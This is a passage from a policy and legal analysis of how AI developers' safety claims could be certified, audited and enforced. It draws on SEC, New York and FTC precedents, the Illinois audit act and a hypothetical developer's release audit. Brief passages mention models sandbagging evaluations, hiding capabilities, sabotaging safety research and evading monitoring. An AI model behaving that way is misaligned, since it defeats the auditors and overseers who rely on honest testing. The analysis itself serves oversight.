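Brown had also signed sub-certifications, internal statements to the executives who certified the company's SEC filings. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC's Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* reports that the judge called the claims based on them "logically unsustainable" because the claims about the filings' risk warnings had failed. A safety chief's signature on a similar internal statement may therefore have little legal effect unless the company's public report is also false.

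The surviving fraud claim rested on SolarWinds' statements to website visitors that it had good password and access practices, not on any theory of controls. The SEC alleged that Brown knew these statements were false. The judge found enough support in the complaint for knowledge or recklessness to let the claim proceed against both Brown and the company.

No court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent. The parties told the judge on July 2, 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle, but they never completed the settlement. On November 20 the SEC dropped the case permanently. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) reports that the only condition was that the defendants waive possible claims against the government, and interprets the outcome as a sign of narrower enforcement. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*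 (2025), says the decision was discretionary and doesn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Still, Peirce and Uyeda were in the commission's majority by then, so new cases like Activision's seemed unlikely in the near term.

Security officers had their own reason to welcome the dismissal. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that many feared the SEC's approach would turn honest internal assessments into evidence against the people who wrote them. AI safety staff who write down a model's dangers could share that fear.

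### New York's yearly cybersecurity filing

New York's Department of Financial Services requires executives to sign a statement about the security program itself. Its regulation, known as Part 500, covers banks, insurers, cryptocurrency businesses and other companies that it licenses. By April 15 each year, a covered company must file one of two documents:

- A certification that it materially complied with the regulation during the previous calendar year, based on enough data and documentation to demonstrate this.
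- An acknowledgment that it did not materially comply, which names every section it fell short of, describes the nature and extent of the failure, and gives a timetable for fixing it or confirms that the company has done so.

The company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign both documents. Amendments adopted in November 2023 added this requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and the first filings under the new rules were due in April 2024. One person at a small agency may have to sign in both places, according to *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, Big I New York's guide for insurance agents.

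The same amendments introduced the acknowledgment. BakerHostetler explains that under the old rule, a company could not certify compliance if it had found any shortfall during the year, even a minor one it had quickly fixed. Few large companies go a year without a minor lapse, so many must have been tempted to certify anyway. Companies can now file honestly, either by certifying that they "materially" complied or by acknowledging that they did not.

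The signers certify compliance with rules someone else wrote. Some rules are specific. For example, companies must require more than a password to log in, keep an inventory of computer systems and notify the department of certain incidents within 72 hours. Other rules leave more to the company's assessment of its risks. The security chief must also report to the board, or an equivalent body, which must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it.

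The department doesn't routinely check the evidence behind a filing when it arrives. Under the original rule, according to JD Supra, companies submit no supporting papers but must keep them for five years in case examiners ask. The largest companies must also have their security programs independently audited, though their own internal auditors may do this. The filings go to the department, so customers and researchers generally can't use them to check a company's public claims.

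According to Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification*, filing a false certification is itself a violation, and the signer could be personally liable. Part 500 sets no fixed fine, and the department relies on its general powers under state financial law. National Securities, a brokerage firm, paid $3 million in 2021, and the cruise company Carnival, which held insurance licences, paid $5 million in 2022. The department found that both had improperly certified compliance, but the settlements also covered other violations, so it is unknown how much of each penalty was for the false certification. No published settlement appears to have penalised an individual signer.

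In both cases the department discovered the false certifications while investigating data breaches. It had not learned of the weaknesses from the filings, but once it found them, it could bring an additional charge for the false certifications. No study appears to have tested whether companies that file have fewer breaches than similar companies that don't, or whether the second signature made the filings more accurate.

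### Facebook's privacy certifications

The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook, now Meta, requires a named chief executive to certify a privacy program rather than financial accounts. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about who could see their information. The government alleged in 2019 that Facebook had broken that settlement, and the company agreed to a $5 billion penalty and a much stricter order. Two FTC commissioners voted against the deal because they thought it would neither fix the underlying problems nor deter new ones.

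The text, FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), requires Mark Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers to sign a certification every quarter. It makes two statements:

- Facebook has a privacy program that meets the order's requirements "in all material respects".
- Facebook is not aware of any material noncompliance that it has neither corrected nor disclosed to the FTC.

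A yearly certification makes the same two statements about the whole order. When the FTC announced the settlement, it warned that a false certification would expose the signers to individual civil and criminal penalties.

The order also requires Zuckerberg to rely "solely" on his personal knowledge, sub-certifications from staff who run the program, and certain internal reports and summaries. He does not have to investigate further, so he could honestly sign a false certification if his subordinates had misled him. But a warning sent to him directly would become part of his personal knowledge.

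Facebook's program has an outside check that New York's filing often lacks. An independent assessor, chosen by the company and approved by the FTC, examines the program for its first six months and then every two years for twenty years. The assessor must explain why the evidence is sufficient and may not rely mainly on management's assertions. The assessor meets with a committee of independent directors every quarter, partly without managers present, and the company can't remove the assessor without that committee's consent. The order states that it doesn't change directors' legal duties, but the assessor's warnings to the committee could serve as red flags.

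### What later enforcement showed

The consulting firm Protiviti delivered the first assessment in July 2021. According to MLex, a legal news service, the assessment found that Facebook had invested heavily and put the main elements of a program in place, but that "substantial additional work is required". Facebook said publicly in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that the effort had already improved virtually every aspect of how it protected privacy. Outsiders could not easily judge between these accounts because the copy that MLex obtained had whole paragraphs blacked out, including some on the evidence the assessor had reviewed (*Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*).

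The FTC did see the full report and used it in May 2023, when it alleged that the number and seriousness of the gaps put the public at risk and that Facebook had failed to set up an effective privacy program. It also alleged that the company had misled users about two products. Apps that people had stopped using could still receive some of their data, and coding errors let children on Messenger Kids talk to contacts their parents had not approved. The FTC proposed stricter terms, including a ban on profiting from minors' data.

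The public version of the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* does not charge anyone with a false certification. This may be because certification began only after the existing order's first anniversary, so the first full quarter it covered started in July 2021. Protiviti's review had ended in April 2021, and the alleged deception about the two products had ended in 2019 and 2020. The case therefore provides evidence about the assessor, who found and reported problems, but almost none about whether Zuckerberg's certifications were accurate or changed his behaviour. Large parts of the document are redacted and may describe later failures.

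Meta called the case "a political stunt" that relied on years-old incidents, and argued that only a court could change the settlement. A district judge refused to intervene in 2023, but an appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the government was still asking the district court to let the FTC proceed. By then, three years after the allegations, no tribunal had decided whether Meta's privacy program fell short.

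A former employee's lawsuit bears more directly on what Zuckerberg knew. Attaullah Baig, who headed security at Meta's WhatsApp, says he wrote to Zuckerberg in January 2024 about violations of the FTC order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*. If the letter described real and material violations and Zuckerberg read it, he could not easily have certified afterward that Meta knew of none, unless the company had fixed them or told the FTC. No court has found that the violations took place.

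Baig sued for retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections. A judge dismissed the claim in March 2026, partly because his reports about cybersecurity did not concern internal accounting controls (Kim, 2026, *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*). The judge let him amend his complaint, and Meta has asked the court to reject the fourth version. An AI developer's employee who reported a skipped safety test might likewise have to connect it to a securities violation or fraud before Sarbanes-Oxley protected them.

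In a different kind of case, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about its data practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. This was by far the largest judgment over Meta's privacy claims. Like an AI developer's safety claims, Meta's false statements were made to the public.

### Certifying model safety

The three existing systems differ most in who checks the signed statement.

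| | SEC disclosure controls | New York's Part 500 | Facebook order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What executives certify | They evaluated the controls that bring them reportable information | The company materially complied last year, unless it files an admission that it did not | The privacy program meets the order, and the company knows of no material failure left uncorrected and undisclosed |
| Standard | SEC rules on what reports must contain | A state regulation on cybersecurity | Program requirements written into the order |
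| Who checks | The SEC, usually after something goes wrong | State examiners, plus independent audits at the largest companies | An assessor approved by the FTC |
| Who sees the result | The public | The department | The FTC, with redacted versions for the public |
| Cost of a false signature | Civil penalties, or criminal ones under section 906 for a knowingly false report | Settlements of $3 million and $5 million that also covered other violations | Possible individual penalties, but no known case |

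New York and the FTC wrote the requirements that executives certify, but AI developers write their own frameworks, often in loose terms, so a general certificate of compliance would be almost impossible to prove false. A certificate would mean more if it covered specific facts, such as whether every test named in the framework finished before release. Larkfield's chief executive could not honestly have certified that every test had finished, and the test logs would have proved such a certificate false. A certificate that a model's remaining risk is acceptable would mostly show what the signer believed.

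New York's acknowledgment of noncompliance would work well for AI developers. A company that admits weaknesses only to a regulator, with a timetable for repairs, probably faces less of the penalty that Rice and colleagues found for admitting them publicly. But customers and researchers would learn nothing from the admission, so only the state could use it to verify a safety claim.

Timing is a harder problem. New York's filing covers the previous calendar year, and by April a developer may have released several new models. Facebook's quarterly certificates are more frequent but still look backwards. The closest thing to a check before release is a term the FTC proposed in 2023, which would bar Meta from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. A similar rule could have held back Larkfield's model in March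 if the assessor had treated the missing test as a material gap. It would also have given one outside firm the power to delay every launch. The FTC does not appear to have made a final decision on the proposal, and Meta is still asking a court to stop the proceeding.

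## What an audit of AI safety controls would examine

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers' safety practices, under a bill the governor signed on July 6, 2026. The audits will cover every large frontier developer from 2028, whereas Facebook's privacy assessor examined one company under a settlement. Auditors will measure each developer mainly against a safety framework that the developer wrote.

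### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the developer's safety framework, the transparency report that accompanies each new model, and false statements about catastrophic risk. Section 10 requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor must check whether it did.

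*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, but the enrolled text is narrower. The duties to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor who followed the text closely could leave them out.

The auditor's report must contain:

- a statement of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10,
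- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance,
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority,
- the audit's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest,
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

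In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite research in which financial audits produced better results when the lead auditor had to sign. They add that requiring a signature discourages a firm from lending its name to work that a subcontractor did.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, and must get access to all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits make sense for model weights, but if they applied to everything, the auditor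 would have little evidence to show anyone who later questioned the findings.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Officials who request the report are also entitled only to a redacted version. However, the act exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish the report.

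A developer that fails to commission the audit or publish the report risks a penalty of as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that, the same maximums as for breaking its framework. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless or false report.

### What the act leaves out

Illinois borrowed the idea of an outside opinion on internal controls from financial auditing, but it adopted only some of what supports such an opinion under section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

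| Feature | Section 404(b) | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over the accounts | Compliance with section 10, and the controls behind it |
| Criteria | Accounting rules and a recognised control framework | The act's list of topics and the developer's own framework |
| Management's own assessment | Required every year | Not required |
| Auditing standard | One written for this kind of audit | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
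| Failing result | An adverse opinion for any material weakness | No definition of "substantially complied" or "material" |
| Who hires the auditor | The audit committee | The developer, with no rule about who decides |
| If the company restricts access | The auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion | No stated consequence for the opinion |
| Signature | The audit firm's, with the lead partner named in a separate filing | The lead auditor's |
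| What the public sees | The whole opinion, usually short | A fuller report, with redactions |
| Who checks the auditor | The PCAOB | Nobody |

The most serious gaps are in the audit criteria and the supervision of auditors. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means accountants' rules for examining financial statements. These rules would help auditors plan an audit, gather evidence and document it, but they give no guidance on what makes a test for biological risk sound. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that are detailed enough to use. They recommend an equivalent of the PCAOB that would set standards, inspect audits and revoke auditors' credentials.

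The Illinois report should be more informative to outsiders in one respect than an opinion under section 404(b). Readers should see the auditor's method and the reason for each material deviation, unless the developer can justify redacting them.

The act doesn't require the auditor to report to independent directors, but a board could arrange this itself. A signed report of serious deviations could then serve as a red flag.

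### Testing one promise

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, promises in its framework that "no model above our threshold is released without a completed biological-risk evaluation." *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make such a promise testable. The company states the required outcome, then lists the controls meant to achieve it. The reviewer tests a random sample of those controls and records any deviations.

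The auditor begins with the criteria, because four terms in the promise are ambiguous. Larkfield's internal documents define them. The "threshold" is 10^26 training operations. A model is "released" when anyone outside the company can use it. The "biological-risk evaluation" is version 4 of a named test protocol, and it is "completed" when every test in the protocol has run on the final version of the model and the head of biosecurity has signed the results. Without such documents, the auditor would have to negotiate the definitions with Larkfield or report that it could not determine compliance.

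Next, the auditor checks that the safety team's list of releases is complete, since a model that skipped the evaluation is the one most likely to be missing. The auditor therefore builds a separate list from records that other people keep, namely server records, customers' bills and the log of training runs. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known product and misses a riskier version elsewhere, such as a preview for partners or a model adapted for one customer. Larkfield announced nine models above the threshold during the year, but its server records show twelve, because three went to selected customers as previews.

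The control is a software gate in Larkfield's release system that keeps a model unavailable until the head of biosecurity enters an approval. To test the design, the auditor checks whether an approval applies to one exact set of weights or to anything with the same product name, and who can override the gate. To test whether the gate works, the auditor can try to release a dummy model without approval, and can check the override log to see whether anyone bypassed the gate during the year.

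For each of the twelve models, the auditor then collects the original test output, the signed approval and the time of release. A digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights do, shows whether Larkfield tested the model it released. The auditor also reruns part of the evaluation, as Larkfield's financial auditor did with the contract comparison.

Whether a case is a deviation depends on the wording of the promise, sometimes in surprising ways:

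- The last test finished a day after release and found nothing worrying. This is a deviation, for the same reason that the missing contract checks in Larkfield's financial audit were a deficiency even though the revenue was right.
- The evaluation ran on an earlier version, and Larkfield trained the model further before releasing it. This is a deviation, because the definition requires the final version.
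- The chief executive waived the evaluation to meet a launch date. This is a deviation unless the framework allows waivers.
- The evaluation found that the model could help someone make a pathogen, and Larkfield released it anyway. This is not a deviation, because the promise requires a completed evaluation and says nothing about the result.

A competent auditor would look for another rule in the framework that covers the last case. If there isn't one, Larkfield has complied.

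### How many cases to check

Auditors often examine a random sample because checking everything would take too long. If a control fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases include no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 5%, a sample of 59 would include no failure only about 4.8% of the time. An auditor who finds no failures in 59 random cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need 299 random cases with no failures.

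| Random cases checked, with no deviations | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failure in 59 cases raises the limit from 5% to about 8%. The auditor would need 93 cases with no more than one failure to bring it back to 5%.

Sampling suits controls that operate thousands of times a year, such as the approval of staff requests for access to model weights, but it is a poor way to check twelve releases. If one had gone out without the evaluation, an auditor who picked six at random would miss it half the time. Picking eleven would still leave a one-in-twelve chance of missing it. The auditor should check all twelve, which isn't much work compared with developing one frontier model.

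Checking every release establishes what happened last year but is weaker evidence about next year. If each release counts as a separate trial of the gate, twelve clean releases are still consistent with a gate that fails up to 22% of the time. The auditor's inspection of the software and of who can override it is therefore better evidence of reliability than the clean record.

Auditors also have to judge how many failures are too many, because the arithmetic can't settle that. A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for contract checks if the finance director would catch a large error later. For biological-risk evaluations, the same rate means releasing one model in twenty without knowing whether it is dangerous, and nobody can reliably take back what users learned from it. Financial auditors can add up errors in dollars and compare the total with profit. AI safety auditors have no such unit,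 so two of them could look at the same skipped evaluation and disagree about whether Larkfield had "substantially complied".

### Compliance and adequacy

Even a perfect result would show only that Larkfield followed its framework (compliance), not that the framework is good enough (adequacy). Suppose two of the twelve models could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, but Larkfield's evaluation is too easy to reveal it in either. The auditor would still report no deviations, because all twelve evaluations finished on time.

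An evaluation can miss a model's dangerous abilities if the testers don't know how to draw them out, or if the questions measure textbook knowledge but not the practical steps that stop most amateurs. The model may also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Rerunning the same evaluation would reproduce these errors. To find them, an auditor would have to design different tests, which takes different expertise from checking records.

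The threshold can be wrong too. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. A Larkfield model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations might be as dangerous as last year's largest, and the promise wouldn't cover it. Larkfield could also set the threshold so high that it kept its promise without evaluating any model.

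The Illinois act addresses adequacy only slightly. Its auditor must assess internal controls in detail, and a demanding auditor might criticise a weak evaluation in that assessment. But the recommendations the act calls for concern "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", so an auditor who thought the evaluation was too easy would have no clear duty to mention it.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would separate compliance audits from judgments about safety. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. That organization would judge whether the company had reduced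 catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes these organizations, compared their work to crash-testing a car and distinguished it from auditing whether a company kept its word.

Verifying a model against the bill's benchmark would be harder than the comparison to a crash test suggests. A crash test has a fixed speed, a standard dummy and a measured force. The verifier would have to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of disaster, and informed people disagree widely about both. The compliance audit covers less, but its findings would be much easier to check.

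The bill might also prevent the Illinois audit from starting, because it would bar states from imposing requirements for frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. The summary names the Illinois law as a target. The House referred the bill to committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Congress does not appear to have passed it. Its penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day would be much heavier than those in Illinois.

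### Internal audit and outside reviews

Researchers disagree about who should do this work. One option is an internal audit team that the company employs but that reports to the board. Jonas Schuett argued in 2024 that such a team could cover risks in how a developer is run, which tests of individual models miss. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that he also expected the team to clash with release schedules, lack specialist knowledge and struggle to stay independent in companies dominated by their founders.

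Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels: the model, the surrounding systems, and governance. Larkfield's promise involves all three, so auditors would examine whether the biological-risk evaluation works, test the release gate, and check who may override it. Of the three, findings about models go out of date fastest and cost the most to produce, because each new model or method of attack can invalidate them. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a team that examined models once a year would not reach most of them until well after their release.

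The paper favours a mixed arrangement in which a senior employee runs the audits and brings in outside specialists to provide enough expertise. Others outside the company would still see nothing unless it published the reports. Directors would benefit most, because an internal auditor who found a skipped test would have a duty to report it to the board. In a possible claim over the Hugging Face attack, the weakest point was whether any warning had reached the board.

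Homewood and colleagues prefer an outside reviewer but found no type of firm ready to do the job alone. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI but have less of that experience. The paper's more ambitious options therefore pair an accounting firm with an evaluator or other experts. In the most demanding version, they would review the company every year, with access to everything from board minutes to system logs, and the company would delay some actions until it complied in key areas. Illinois requires no such delay, so a developer could release its next model immediately after an audit that found serious failures.

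Outside review poses risks to the company in addition to the fee. The same paper cites a count of 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that involved outside parties. Employees may also tell outside reviewers less, especially if they fear retaliation or think their words could later help prove negligence. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had nevertheless committed to outside compliance reviews, before any state required them.

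### Levels of assurance

An "audit" can mean three weeks of testing or several years of full access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit so that readers know which kind was done. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
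| 2 | Months; internal records, interviews and models without safeguards | Careless practice and selective reporting of results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; every model, decision and relevant message | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

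At level 1, an auditor would probably have accepted Larkfield's list of nine models. At level 2, the auditor would have a fair chance of finding the three previews. At level 3, the auditor would expect to account for every large use of the company's computers. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible as of January 2026.

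The Illinois act doesn't specify an audit level. Its rule on access could support a level 2 audit but doesn't clearly require one, and a developer might reasonably prefer a cheaper firm that looks less closely. A level 2 audit would also cost about as much as the maximum penalty for a first failure to have any audit. The penalty therefore adds little pressure, though a large developer probably wouldn't skip the audit, since the bad publicity would cost more than the fine.

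The estimates come from people with a stake in such audits. Miles Brundage, formerly a senior policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote them, and several co-authors work for organisations that could carry them out. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune (2026). The levels are still useful because the table shows what the cheaper audits would miss, and companies are most likely to buy those audits.

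Yearly audits at every level can also go out of date within days, because a developer can change a model's instructions, filters or connected tools in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding lapse automatically when the conditions behind it change. Audit reports under the Illinois act have no expiry date, so a customer could still be relying on one after the developer had replaced every model it covered.

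### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois bars an auditor from owning part of the developer, but the developer still selects and pays the auditor, who will usually want to be rehired the next year. Sarbanes-Oxley left the same problem. Even with audit committees and inspections, only 32.4% of the companies in Rice and Weber's study had reported their weak controls in time.

The problem may be worse in AI because there are so few clients. Rules in other fields treat an auditor's independence as doubtful when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist firm that audited only the five main US developers would get an average of 20% of its fees from each. Many of the experts it would want to hire own shares in a developer they used to work for. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require other team members to disclose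 theirs. The Illinois text mentions only the financial interests of "the third party", so it is unclear whether an individual auditor's shares would count.

ARI proposes that government examiners do the work first. Federal officials would set minimum standards, test models and inspect companies' practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps permanent teams assigned to the largest banks. Private verifiers would join only after the government certified that enough competent ones existed. At first, each developer would choose one verifier to work alongside the government's examiners. Later, each kind of risk would have two verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government, and a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controls.

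Comparing two examiners of the same company is clever because it could expose a lenient auditor without waiting for a disaster. ARI would also never let private firms decide whether a framework is adequate, because it considers this a public policy decision. The plan's weak point is staffing. ARI accepts that the government probably couldn't examine every developer continuously as their number grows, and the government would be competing for experts with companies that can pay far more.

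The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* rejects verifiers that developers choose and pay, and proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. Insurers have a financial reason to look hard for dangers because they have to pay the claim if they underestimate one, whereas an auditor who misses a danger still collects the fee. The essay responds to bills like the FRONTIER Act and to a Connecticut law that sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court.

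But an insurer needs information before it can set a price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't currently verify whether businesses using AI have the safeguards they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to do this. Insurers also pay only up to the policy's limit. With a limit of $1 billion, an insurer loses the same amount whether a model causes $1 billion or $100 billion of damage, so its premium would not reflect the worst outcomes, which are the main focus of safety frameworks.

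Insurance and audits may work better together than as alternatives. An insurer could refuse to cover Larkfield without an audit and could choose the auditor, which would remove much of the conflict of interest. Brundage told Fortune that business customers might also demand audits before they buy.

### Certification by the company

Some proposals start with the company's own statement. In 2025, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* suggested a law requiring developers to certify publicly that they comply with their own frameworks, name the corporate officer mainly responsible, and confirm before releasing a model that they had put the framework into practice. The company would make the certification, and no executive would have to sign it. The law would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, but would give a company 30 days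 to correct a violation. Larkfield might then release a model without its evaluation, run the evaluation after the Attorney General complained, and pay no penalty.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, calls for personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls, all modelled on the 2002 act. It argues that AI developers now resemble companies before that act because they report on themselves, know far more than their audience and gain from favourable reports. The comparison is convincing about incentives but weaker on audit criteria, because AI safety has no equivalent of the accounting rules.

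Section 404 combines a statement by management with an audit. Illinois requires only the audit, while Anthropic proposed only the statement. If both were required, Larkfield's auditor could test a specific claim by management, such as that all twelve evaluations were finished before release.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While legislators debated audits, developers voluntarily began to give outside evaluators more access. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, mostly for specific dangerous abilities. Evaluators got wider access in 2026, when METR studied the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

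METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. For one review, it read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* lists them). When Anthropic planned changes to a later report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences.

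In the autumn both companies made longer-term arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describe their terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff members | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
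| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic's terms appear to give METR broader access, while OpenAI's include more groups with different methods. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. The value of either arrangement will depend partly on what the companies count as "narrow" or "confidential", and on how long a delay OpenAI can obtain. A finding published three months late may concern a model that OpenAI has already replaced.

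In its spring report, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Illinois auditors could address part of the redaction problem by including such a statement in their reports, which would require no change in the law. The Illinois act has the developer justify its redactions, but readers have more reason to trust an evaluator who has seen the missing text and can say whether it matters.

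Outside testing has already led OpenAI to extend its monitoring of AI agents, after METR found gaps in it. METR could look for such gaps because OpenAI had allowed it access. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to the evidence, but will have the narrower job of checking whether the company followed its own rules.

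## Legal liability for a false safety claim

An auditor can report that a developer broke its own safety rules, but a false safety claim leads to a penalty or damages only if somebody brings a case. State officials, investors, customers and employees can each sue in some circumstances, and they have to prove different things.

### The state bans on false statements

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois contain the same two bans on false or misleading statements. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans a frontier developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bans a large frontier developer from making such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good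 faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

A developer has to meet both parts of that exception. If the people who wrote Larkfield's system card honestly believed that every test was complete but never asked the testers, they acted in good faith but probably not reasonably. The state could then win without showing that anyone lied. The act doesn't define "materially" or specify who has to prove good faith.

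The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act banned only statements the developer knew were false, and only in documents produced under the act, according to the National Law Review. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, drops both limits and matches California's, so a violation is easier to prove. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's legislators also cut their maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

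The penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but none of the three acts sets a fine for it.

Only the attorneys general can sue for these penalties, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that California's act, unlike the other two, does not expressly rule out private suits. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people who have lost money or property sue over business practices that another statute makes unlawful, sometimes even when that statute gives them no right to sue. A customer who bought access to Larkfield's model because of the false system card might sue under that law for a refund or an injunction, but not for damages. It is unclear whether a court would let a private plaintiff use the frontier act in this way.

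The state bans may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the New York and California laws could be "prime targets" for a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. As of July 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini, the federal government had not challenged either law.

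### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex roughly five weeks after California's act took effect. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as the first the company treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI released a model without the special safeguards that its Preparedness Framework calls for when a model's cyber risk is high. These safeguards are meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI disputes that it violated the law.

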